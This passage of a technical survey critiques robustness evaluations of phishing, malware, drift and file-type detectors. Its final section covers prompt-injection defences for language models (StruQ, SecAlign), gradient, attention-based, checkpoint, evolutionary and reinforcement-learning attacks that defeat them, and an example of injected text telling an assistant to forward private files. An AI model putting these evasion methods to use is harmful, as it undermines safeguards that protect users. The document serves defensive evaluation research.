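The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. With α = 0.5, inputs of 0.6 and 0.9 both give 1.0, and an input of 1.1 gives 1.5. Like the rounding layer described earlier, StepReLU gives PGD no gradient to follow. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) re-tested both systems in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*. They say the original studies reported attack success of roughly 0% with StepReLU in place.

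### What was wrong with the earlier tests

Roh and colleagues reviewed the published tests of four phishing detectors, including these two, and found three recurring faults. One was gradient masking. Three of the four detectors used StepReLU, and nobody had tried an attack designed to get around it.

Another problem was weak attacks. Some tests relied on old methods such as the fast gradient sign method, and PhishIntention's test of the object detector contained a programming error. That test used an existing attack that lowers the score of each object's correct class and raises the score of a wrong one. At every step, the code shortened its list of boxes to attack, apparently by removing those the detector already misclassified. It never put a box back, even if later steps caused the detector to classify it correctly again. When Roh and colleagues implemented the attack correctly, the object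 detector showed no robustness.

The last fault was that the designers of three of the detectors had attacked individual networks but never the complete system. Their tests could not show whether another network would catch a page that fooled the first.

### An objective for each network

For the object detector, Roh and colleagues dropped the idea of swapping labels. If the detector takes a logo for a button, the later networks still receive a box to work with. If it finds nothing, they have almost nothing to examine. The new attack therefore minimises the detector's confidence in every class of object at every candidate position:

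minimise Σᵢ Σ_c f_c(x + δ, tᵢ)

Here x is the screenshot, δ is the perturbation, tᵢ is a candidate box and f_c is the score for class c. The attack uses BPDA with ReLU as the stand-in for StepReLU, a natural choice because the two functions differ by less than α everywhere.

After 100 attack steps, the detector found no objects in 47.6% of 901 screenshots. The figure rose to 94.8% after 400 steps and 95.6% after 800, so stopping at 100 steps would have made the detector look robust on about half of the screenshots.

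For the logo matcher, the attack lowers the total similarity between the altered logo and all the references:

minimise Σᵢ cos( f(x + δ), f(xᵢ) )

where f is the matcher's vector and xᵢ is the i-th reference logo. Before the attack, the system recognised 87% of 29,496 phishing pages. Under attack, it recognised 12% of the 28,856 pages on which it had found a logo. If the first comparison finds no match, the system rescales the logo to the references' resolution and tries again. Only 2% of the altered pages failed to evade the first comparison, so most of the remaining detections came from the second. An attack that passed its gradient through the rescaling might have prevented many of them.

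The objective sums a logo's similarities to the references. Similarity is the right kind of quantity to minimise, but the sum is not consistent with the matcher's decision rule, which recognises a logo if its similarity to any single reference reaches 0.87. Suppose an attack changes a logo's similarities to three references from 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.89, 0.10 and 0.05. The sum falls from 1.40 to 1.04, but the logo still matches because 0.89 is above the threshold. Minimising the largest similarity would follow the decision rule more closely.

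In a trial on 100 pages, the matcher still recognised 16 logos after both 150 and 300 steps. Roh and colleagues found that the logos that resisted the attack were mostly plain brand names on uniform backgrounds. This design may explain the resistance, as they suggest, but the objective could also have contributed.

For the login-page classifier, they ran standard PGD for 30 steps on a copy that used ReLU, then tested the resulting images on the original. The attack succeeded on 84.1% of pages.

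| Network | Criterion | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | finds at least one object | 100% | 4.4% |
| Logo matcher | recognises the brand | 87% | 12% |
| Login-page classifier | recognises a login page | 99.6% | 15.9% |

The classifier had a larger weakness. When Roh and colleagues kept the boxes from a login page and replaced everything else with a blank background, it still classified the result as a login page. They then used the object-removal attack to hide one type of element after another on 384 screenshots. The classifier recognised 376 of them before any removal, 372 without the logos, 144 once the input fields and buttons were also gone, and only one once the text labels were gone too.

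On a larger set of about 10,000 screenshots, hiding every object from the object detector fooled the login-page classifier 99.8% of the time. Attacking the detector therefore worked better than attacking the classifier itself.

### Attacks on the complete system

This dependence also appears in the end-to-end tests. Roh and colleagues adjusted their attacks so that the perturbations would survive rounding to whole pixel values and the system's resizing of screenshots. They then ran the altered screenshots through DynaPhish.

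| Attack | Pages | Recall before | Recall after | Drop in detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Fool the logo matcher and login-page classifier together | 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 58% |

Recall is the share of phishing pages that the system reports. The second attack adds the objectives for the two networks, so a single perturbation has to meet both. Roh and colleagues don't report trying different weights for the two objectives. A better balance might lower recall further, as it did for the CLIP detector in the previous section.

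DynaPhish's web search reduced the success rate of the logo attack only from 87.9% to 84.2%, partly because the search sometimes returned the wrong logo. For one small bank, DynaPhish stored the logo of a large company that was running an event with the bank.

The phishing sites had gone offline, so in the tests the system could not follow links to a login page or try random credentials. Roh and colleagues assumed that the credential check would catch every login page that reached it, which favours the detector.

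### How fair the comparison is

The difference from the original figure of about 0% could be partly due to larger perturbations rather than better attacks. Roh and colleagues don't give the perturbation budgets of the original tests, and they couldn't work out from the paper or the code how PhishIntention's designers had attacked the logo matcher. For their own attacks on the logo matcher and the login-page classifier, Roh and colleagues used a limit of "16 pixels", presumably a change of up to 16/255 in each pixel value. That is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. They state no such limit for the object-removal attack.

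The results also don't separate the effect of the repaired gradients from that of the new objectives, because Roh and colleagues didn't run the same attacks with StepReLU's own gradient. Their success rates include pages that the system missed before any change. In the combined attack, these made up 446 of the 2,000 pages, so the 58% drop in detections measures the attack's effect better than the reported 67.3% success rate.

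These points do not justify the original claim. If it covered only perturbations much smaller than 16/255, it covered little of what a phisher can do, since usually no one looks at the screenshots an automated detector checks. The corrected object-detector attack is also a closer comparison than the others, because it kept the earlier attack's goal and changed only the faulty code.

A separate test of StepReLU supports the same conclusion. In *It Doesn’t Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues redrew logos with altered fonts and an image generator instead of adding faint noise. Their attack doesn't use a classifier's gradient, so masking that gradient should make little difference. After they installed StepReLU throughout the logo matcher, 553 of 556 altered pages still got past PhishIntention. The lowest success rate for any of the 17 brands was 93%.

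Hao and colleagues also show that tests of single components can mislead in the other direction, by making an attack look much stronger than it is in use. An earlier attack had produced logos that fooled the matcher, but only 5.5% of them got through the complete system.

Roh and colleagues also proposed a defence, but tested it less strictly than they had tested StepReLU. When they blurred each logo slightly before matching, the system recognised 72.9% of 25,753 altered logos. For the object detector, blurring cut the share of altered screenshots with no detected object from 95.6% to 0.3%. But they had made all these images without including the blur in the attack, and the same kind of test had made StepReLU look strong. Blurring has an exact derivative, so an attacker can include it just as Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step. Until someone runs that attack, these results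 don't show that blurring works against an attacker who accounts for it.

### Features that are 0 or 1

Many Android malware detectors classify an app from a list of ones and zeros rather than directly from its code. Each number records whether the app has a certain feature, such as requesting a particular permission or calling a particular function. PGD and similar attacks are designed for inputs that can change by any amount, but these features can only be 0 or 1, so the evaluator has to round the attack's output, which can undo the attack.

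Suppose a detector weights all features equally, and the attacker needs to raise their total by 1. Adding one feature changes the input by a Euclidean length of 1. Raising 100 features from 0 to 0.01 gives the same total with a length of 0.1. An attack that minimises length, such as Carlini and Wagner's, would therefore make the second change, and rounding to the nearest whole number would then set all 100 features back to 0. Earlier studies also used random rounding, which would turn each 0.01 into a 1 with a probability of 1%, so 37% of the time it would add no features.

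Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, propose a method they call Prioritized Binary Rounding:

1. Sort the features by how much the continuous attack changed them.
2. Start from the original app and switch the most changed feature fully to 1 or 0.
3. Run the detector, and stop if it classifies the app as benign.
4. Otherwise, switch the next feature and test again.

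They compared this with the two older methods on an undefended network and three defended ones. The table gives attack success rates. The second attack, σ-zero, minimises the number of changed features instead of the length of the change.

| Model | Carlini and Wagner, best older rounding | Carlini and Wagner, new rounding | σ-zero, best older rounding | σ-zero, new rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
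| Undefended | 49% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26% | 68% | 79% | 86% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37% | 65% | 81% | 93% |
| PAD-SMA | 8% | 37% | 70% | 80% |

With Carlini and Wagner's attack and the older rounding, an undefended network would appear to withstand half of all attacks. The error is smaller for σ-zero because it makes fewer, larger changes, which rounding is less likely to erase.

### The σ-binary attack

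Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built an attack for binary features from the start. Some of the defences they tested include a second network that looks for adversarial inputs. It gives each app a score g and flags the app if g exceeds a threshold τ. Their σ-binary attack minimises

L = max( z(1) − z(0), −κ₁ ) + C · max( g(x + δ) − τ, −κ₂ ) + (1/d) Σᵢ δᵢ² / ( δᵢ² + σ )

Here z(1) and z(0) are the logits for "malicious" and "benign", and d is the number of features. The first term is a margin that falls as the benign logit rises relative to the malicious one. The second term is the equivalent margin for the adversarial-input detector, multiplied by a weight C that the attack finds by repeated trials. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how far past each boundary the input must move before the corresponding term stops falling.

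The last term approximates the share of features that change. With σ = 0.001, for example, a full change of 1 contributes almost 1 to the sum, and a change of 0.01 contributes about 0.09. In the earlier example, 100 tiny changes now add about nine times as much to the sum as one full change, so the attack is no longer biased towards them.

The attack rounds its current solution at every step, checks whether the rounded app evades both networks, and keeps the successful version with the fewest changes. Once the search settles, the attack varies κ₁ and κ₂ to explore both sides of the boundary, because rounding can push a solution back across it.

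Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the attack for up to 10,000 steps on each of 3,104 malicious apps described by 10,000 features. The attacker had white-box access. Any app the second network flagged counted as malicious. The table gives success rates by the number of features changed.

| Model | Type of defence | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | Any number | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | none | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
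| KDE | detector | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | detector | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN+ | detector | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | detector | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | adversarial training | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | adversarial training | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | both | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |

The four defences that only added a detector gave practically no protection. Adversarial training helped. The typical successful attack against AT-MaxMA needed 30 changes instead of four.

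PAD-SMA shows the largest gap from earlier results. Earlier tests used 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. σ-binary succeeds 94.56% of the time. The new objective explains only part of the increase, because a well-tuned PGD attack with the new rounding reached 79.9%. Longer runs, better settings and better rounding seem to have contributed more, although the earlier tests may have used other apps or a differently trained model.

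Without the detector term, σ-binary succeeded against PAD-SMA only 3.3% of the time, because PAD-SMA's second network flagged nearly everything else. The model, apps and search method were the same as in the test that included it, so leaving that network out of the objective hid more than 90 percentage points of vulnerability.

The earlier figure should also have raised suspicion by itself. An attacker who may change any number of features can make a malicious app's features resemble those of a benign one, so an unlimited attack should almost always succeed, unless features that the attacker cannot change reveal that the app is malicious. The same reasoning led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect a defence that recognised uniform grey images. The results at 10 and 50 changes are more informative for judging the defences.

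PAD-SMA's remaining resistance also has a price. It classified 10.4% of benign apps as malicious, compared with 3.1% for the undefended network.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked lists of app features rather than working apps. If some of their changes to those features are impossible in a real app, their reported success rates are too high. An attack that makes changes the threat model doesn't allow can make a defence look weaker than it is, so its result is no longer an upper bound on robustness.

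### What adversarial training gains

Adversarial training reduced the success of small attacks in these tests, but how much it helps depends on which attacks the evaluator uses. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of Android malware classifier on examples from four attacks. They then tested the classifiers with two attacks that produce working apps: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which uses no knowledge of its internals.

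They first correct for a simple source of overstatement. If the attacker may change only a few features, even an ordinary classifier survives some attacks, and this has nothing to do with the training. Their estimate of the part due to adversarial training is

R(AT) = R(h) − ( R(v, limited) − R(v, unlimited) )

R(h) is the trained classifier's accuracy under the limited attack. The other two terms are the ordinary classifier's accuracy under the same attack and under one with no limit. If these three figures are 70%, 40% and 5%, the limit on changes accounts for 35 points (40 − 5), which leaves 35 (70 − 35) for the training. A plain before-and-after comparison would give 30 (70 − 40). The formula gives 5 more because it also attributes to the training the 5% accuracy that the ordinary classifier keeps under an unlimited attack. If that accuracy is close to zero, the two methods give nearly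 the same result.

Training against one attack often gave no protection from the other. The table shows corrected accuracies for deep networks that used a large set of features, in which most entries are 0:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy under PK-Greedy | Accuracy under EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.5% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| PGD | 32.6% | 27.9% |

All three networks trained with a limit of 50 changes. JSMA and PGD work on feature lists and need not produce a working app, yet training on their examples protected the network better across the two tests than training on PK-Greedy's did. The ranking changed with a smaller and denser set of features. A network trained on EvadeDroid's examples scored 94.3% against PK-Greedy and 85.5% against EvadeDroid.

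Deep networks lost almost no accuracy on ordinary apps, but training a linear classifier with PGD at the largest limit reduced its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.1% to 72.6%.

Someone who tested only the training attack would put the first network at 63.6% and miss that the other attack defeats it almost every time. In some of these tests, EvadeDroid also succeeded more often than PK-Greedy, although it uses less knowledge of the model. Bostani and colleagues conclude that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge doesn't imply robustness against one with none. Strictly speaking, an attacker with full knowledge can also run EvadeDroid, so robustness against every such attacker would imply robustness against attackers with no knowledge. The result shows that PK-Greedy is not the strongest attack available to an attacker who knows the model.

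### Drift detectors

Malware changes over time, so a classifier gradually becomes outdated. A drift detector looks for files that differ from the training data and passes the most unusual ones to a human analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a classifier and a drift detector together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A malicious file evades detection only if the classifier labels it benign and the drift detector doesn't rank it among the 500 most unusual files, which is the number the analyst can inspect.

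The two parts learn from different losses. The classifier trains on cross-entropy. The drift detector CADE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short vector and then reconstructs them. Its contrastive loss pulls files of the same class together and pushes malicious and benign files apart. CADE then scores a file against each class i:

a(i) = | d(i) − m(i) | / ( b · m(i) )

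Here d(i) is the distance from the file's vector to the centre of the class, m(i) is the median distance for training files, and b is a constant. A file counts as unusual if its score is high for every class.

Yang and colleagues made some perturbations by minimising the classifier's cross-entropy for the label "benign", and others by minimising the squared distance to the centre of the benign class in an autoencoder. Both methods worked well against the classifier alone. On a set of Windows files, their success rates rose from 78–79% at the smallest perturbation limit to 95.6–100% at the largest.

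With CADE added, the attacks' success rate could fall as the perturbations grew, and it fell faster for attacks that used cross-entropy. Cross-entropy rewards any change that makes the classifier more confident, including extreme feature values unlike those in the training data. CADE flags files with such values because its autoencoder places them far from the benign centre.

An attacker with a larger budget can still make a small change, so the success of the best attack can't fall as the budget grows. The decline in measured success therefore shows that the objective is not consistent for the combined system, not that CADE is more robust to large changes than to small ones.

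The result was different for another drift detector, Transcendent, even when it used the same kind of autoencoder. Transcendent draws a straight boundary between the two classes and treats files close to it as unusual. Large perturbations that targeted the classifier then worked better than those that targeted the benign centre, because a file far from the centre can also lie far inside the benign side of the boundary, where Transcendent treats it as typical. Attacks made for a malware classifier therefore transfer poorly to CADE because of both the contrastive loss and the rule that CADE applies to the autoencoder's output.

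Yang and colleagues never combined the two objectives. The natural next test is an attack that lowers the classifier's cross-entropy while keeping the drift score low. It would probably succeed more often than an attack that uses either objective alone.

### Attackers without the weights

Most of these tests assume a white-box attacker. An obvious objection is that criminals rarely have a detector's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues made this objection the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Nasr and colleagues agree that very few gradient-based attacks are known to have harmed a production system. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods.

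In an easier attack on phishing detectors, Roh and colleagues covered half of each logo at a random position, using no knowledge of the system. The more effective of two versions cut DynaPhish's recall from 0.79 to 0.48. Covering a third of the logo or less left recall between 0.68 and 0.78.

If simple methods work this well, though, that is no reason to trust a high robustness figure. It shows that attackers can defeat a detector without using gradients, and a white-box test would at least have warned its designers.

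An attacker can also prepare a gradient-based attack with limited knowledge. In the drift-detector study, the attacker had no access to the real models and knew only 10% of the training files. Yang and colleagues trained substitute models on those files and computed a single perturbation, which they applied to every malicious file. This attack produced the success rates above, between 78% and 100% on the classifier alone. Attacks often transfer much less reliably between image classifiers, so whether hiding the weights offers protection needs to be tested in each case.

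The objection is more convincing as an argument about priorities. A company may reasonably fix a weakness that anyone can exploit before one that can be exploited only with access to the model's weights.

### The Gmail file-type model

Some attackers do have the weights, because companies publish them. It is impractical for Gmail to run every malware scanner on every attachment, so it first identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type. It identifies types partly with Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same weights. Magika's developers had said openly that they had not designed it to withstand attacks.

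Nasr and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient, an attack on language models. It uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries other values for them, and keeps the replacement that helps most. When the attack could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files. A real attack must leave the file usable, so they also tested changing only bytes that don't affect how the file works. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

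These rates measure Magika's errors, not how much malware reached an inbox, because Gmail also runs other checks. With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues got one altered malicious PDF through the complete system to an account of their own. This shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

The researchers then looked for a defence against transfer attacks, in which the attacker lacks the model's exact weights. Retraining Magika from a different random start reduced the success rate with ten changed bytes to 35% when the attacker prepared the files on one substitute model. An attacker who trained many substitutes and fooled them all at once succeeded almost as often as one attacking Magika directly. Changing which parts of the file the model reads failed similarly, as an attacker who could train enough substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial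 training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

The defence that Google deployed scrambles each file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The network then trains on the scrambled bytes. Complete encryption would turn even a one-bit change into an entirely different input and make the files very hard to classify, but a single round keeps enough of the pattern for the network to learn from. An attacker who had 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

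This result is not directly comparable with 13 bytes and 90%, because the first attacker had the deployed weights, while the second had neither the weights nor the key. A fairer baseline is the transfer attack on a retrained Magika without scrambling, and the defence clearly improves on that. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attacker could still succeed, as could one able to run a large search by querying the system.

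The defence nearly follows the rule from cryptography that only a replaceable key should need to stay secret. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker know the algorithm and the training method, and relied on the key to prevent transfer. But replacing the key means retraining the network, which takes far more work than changing a password. The weights must also stay secret, since an attacker with both the weights and the key could attack the network directly.

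## Test language-model defences against prompt injection

The attack on Gmail's file-type model came from research on language models. These models process a user's request and any accompanying material, such as an email or a web page, as one sequence of tokens. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that material and the model follows it. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward private files. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is not the attacker.

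Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit for images. An attacker who controls a web page can usually add as many tokens as they like, so a 20-token limit mostly reduces the amount of computation the evaluator needs.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Some defences fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, separate the user's request from the data with reserved tokens, and filter those tokens out of the data so that an attacker can't imitate them. They then train the model on a mixture of examples. They leave half of the examples unchanged and put a second instruction inside the data of the others, except where an example has no data. The correct response always answers only the real request. If x is the whole input and r⁺ is that response, training minimises

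L = −log p(r⁺ | x)

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this loss is incomplete. A classifier has few classes, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model can give an astronomical number of responses, and it can make r⁺ much more likely while hardly changing the probability of r⁻, the response to the injected instruction. SecAlign therefore trains on both responses, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

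L = −log σ( β · [ log( p(r⁺ | x) / p₀(r⁺ | x) ) − log( p(r⁻ | x) / p₀(r⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of r⁻ by 30 and leaves that of r⁺ unchanged, the bracket is 30 and the loss falls to 0.05. On one model, the average log-probability of r⁻ fell to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ.

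### What the designers measured

Both teams used the same test. They injected 208 sets of data with an instruction to print a particular word, and counted an attack as successful if the model obeyed. StruQ reduced the success of every hand-written attack to 2% or less. The strongest attack they tried was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), also used in the Gmail attack. Here it searches for a short run of tokens to add to the injected instruction. Against StruQ, it still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model and 56% on a Mistral model, compared with 97% and 99% without the defence.

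StruQ also tested an adaptive attack whose separators resembled the reserved tokens but passed the filter. It succeeded at most 1% of the time. This tested the filter thoroughly, but the attack on the trained model was still generic.

SecAlign's designers ran GCG against both defences on five models. The "Instruct" models had already had extensive commercial training in following instructions.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
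|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 84% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 43% | 9% |

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier results as an attack success rate of about 60% against StruQ and about 0% against SecAlign. These figures come from different models. The rates against StruQ and SecAlign were 60% and 14% on one model, and 4% and 0% on the other. SecAlign still had the lower rate on every model.

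The near-zero figures also depended on the test. On a broader benchmark with thousands of different injected instructions, a simple hand-written attack succeeded against SecAlign 11% of the time when the instruction came at the start of the data. SecAlign's training examples had all placed the injected instruction at the end.

Chen and colleagues also interpret the progress of GCG's search as evidence that SecAlign is robust. GCG quickly drove its objective close to zero on the undefended model and on StruQ, but on SecAlign the objective ended higher than it had started on StruQ. However, the search may have stalled because the attack was weak. They do say that future attacks may evade SecAlign and that it should not be the only protection.

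### Why the standard search stalls

GCG's objective depends only on the probabilities of the model's output. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer the attacker wants, the attack minimises

L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The objective is sound, because a low enough value means that the model gives the answer the attacker wants, but it is hard to find an input that achieves this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 20 positions. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a token, but an attacker can only replace the whole token. As with the rounding layer, the gradient may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a replacement.

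Pandya and colleagues measured how much the gradient helps. On 50 examples, they compared GCG, which uses the gradient to pick candidate replacements, with a search that picked them at random. Both methods started from the same tokens, tried the same number of candidates, and calculated the objective for each candidate before choosing one. The average difference between their best results was close to zero. In single runs one method often did much better than the other, but these differences shrank when the team averaged over several starting points, so the choice of starting point mattered more than the gradient.

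*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports a similar effect in 28 runs of an automated attack on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. The random seed changed the outcome by up to a factor of eight, and the algorithm's settings had a smaller effect. One failed run of such an attack is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

### An objective based on attention

Pandya and colleagues built a different objective from the model's layers. A language model contains many attention heads. Whenever the model produces a token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and this determines how much each of them contributes to the head's output. If the injected instruction were the only text, the model would simply follow it. The attack therefore tries to move the attention onto that instruction and away from everything else:

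L = Σₕ wₕ · (1 − aₕ)

Here aₕ is the share of head h's attention that falls on the injected instruction. A head that gives it 30% of its attention contributes 0.7 times its weight wₕ. The weight reflects how strongly small changes in that head's attention affect the probability of the wanted answer. Most heads barely affect that probability, so shifting their attention would improve an unweighted objective without bringing the attack closer to success. In the team's tests, these weights worked better than treating all heads equally or using only the first or last layer.

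A model could attend to an instruction and still refuse it, so the attack finishes by optimising the ordinary output objective. The evaluator judges success by the model's response rather than by its attention.

### How much the new objective explains

The headline results are success rates of 75% on a Mistral model and 57% on a Llama-3 model, both defended with SecAlign. The team describes these as needing a "modest increase" in the token budget, from 20 to 25. This raises the question of whether the better objective or the larger budget produced the improvement. Their own results at equal budgets help to answer it:

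| Added tokens | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, attention | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The 75% on Mistral and GCG's 32.5% both came with the original 20-token budget, so the budget did not cause the 42.5-point gap.

On Llama-3, the success rate rose by 45 points, from 12.5% for GCG with 20 tokens to 57.5% for the attention attack with 25. Changing the objective adds 7.5 points at 20 tokens and 25 points at 25 tokens, so it accounts for between a sixth and just over half of the increase, and the larger budget accounts for the rest. Across all eight comparisons at equal budgets, the success rate was on average 22.5 points higher with the new objective.

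The original 20 tokens all followed the injected instruction, while the extra tokens in the larger budget came before it. The first five extra tokens raised GCG's success by 20 points on Llama-3 and 25 on Mistral, but the next five added only 2.5 points on each, so the new position may have helped more than the number of tokens.

These figures come from 40 examples, so each example counts for 2.5 percentage points. The Llama-3 difference at 20 tokens is eight successes against five, which could easily be chance. The Mistral difference is larger, at 30 against 13.

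Another part of the change is unrelated to attention. The SecAlign paper reported GCG success rates of 0% and 1% on the Instruct models, while Pandya and colleagues measured 12.5% and 32.5% with the same kind of attack and the same number of tokens. Pandya and colleagues recommend random starting points instead of a fixed one, which may account for some of the difference. They also dropped ten of their 50 examples because of hardware limits. If those were the longest, the remaining set favoured the attacker, since an injected instruction stands out more in short data.

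Even without the new attention objective, GCG with 20 tokens succeeded against StruQ on 28 of 40 examples for Mistral and 23 of 40 for Llama-3. The attention attack then succeeded on 10 of the remaining 12 examples for Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 for Llama-3, which raised the combined success rates to 95% and 77.5%. Some of these extra successes may come from having a second try, because GCG was not rerun from another random start on the same examples.

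### Starting from training checkpoints

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary output objective but changed the attack's starting point. Fine-tuning alters a model gradually, and developers can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The early checkpoints are still nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model. The evaluator attacks an early checkpoint, uses the resulting attack as the starting point against a later one, and repeats this until reaching the finished model.

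In tests on three models with 50 examples each, the checkpoint attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Standard GCG had reached 6% on the Llama-3 model with SecAlign. Giving GCG as many steps as the checkpoint attack used in total improved its results only slightly, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference. On another benchmark, where each of 20 examples had a different injected instruction, the checkpoint attack succeeded 80% of the time and GCG with the same number of steps succeeded 15% of the time. Using checkpoints also raised a second search algorithm's success rate from 0% to 80%.

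These results show that the output objective can succeed nearly every time from a good starting point, so in the attention experiment it was hard to optimise rather than inconsistent. The attention objective may help mainly by supplying such a starting point, since Pandya and colleagues also finish with the output objective. Yang and colleagues found that their attack gradually moved the finished model's attention from the user's request to the injected instruction, although their objective did not include attention.

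### An auditing device or a realistic attacker

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't have the checkpoints. They propose the method for developers, who do have them and can use them to test a defence before release. A defence that withstands an unrealistically strong attacker should also withstand a realistic one.

A defence may fail this test and still be adequate in practice. Whether the failure matters depends on what the robustness figure is meant to show. If it is meant to show whether harmful inputs exist, it doesn't matter how the evaluator found one, because the finished model receives only text and the text found by the checkpoint attack works on it. If the figure is meant to predict how often criminals will succeed, the evaluator has a real advantage over them, because they don't have the checkpoints.

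Yang and colleagues therefore tried the attack without real checkpoints. When both the original and the defended model are public, an attacker can make substitute checkpoints by blending their weights. The attack using these substitutes succeeded on 90% of 20 examples (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%).

They also looked for a single piece of text that works with many different requests, because an attacker often can't see what the user asked. The text they found using the Llama-3 model with SecAlign succeeded on 75.3% of 198 new examples from the same dataset, while the text found by GCG never succeeded. The same text also succeeded 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with an improved version of the defence, so an attacker can use it there without access to that model's weights.

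Attack text prepared on Mistral and Qwen models never transferred to the Llama-based target. The blending method also requires public weights, so it doesn't apply to commercial models with private weights. Only the developer can run the checkpoint attack on those models, as an audit. But for open models with close relatives, the evidence suggests that realistic attackers could exploit much of what the checkpoint attack finds.

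### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

The strongest attacks on StruQ and SecAlign described so far all use a model's weights at some stage. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, shows that this is often unnecessary. The team chose among four kinds of search for each of twelve defences:

- Gradient search, which resembles GCG. They consider it unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
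- Reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking language model to write better injections from the scores of its earlier attempts.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human testers, who took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, it succeeded 98% of the time and gradient search 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading the data. Against this defence, reinforcement learning made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy. Evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, whose designers had reported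 a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark.

For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues compared evolutionary search with the benchmark's fixed attack. The benchmark, AgentDojo, consists of everyday tasks for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. Two of the models they tested, both from 2025, gave quite different results:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
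|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data. The next four defences in the table are separate detectors. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

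The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Anyone who tested a defence on this model with only the fixed attack would have reported perfect security, whether or not the defence worked.

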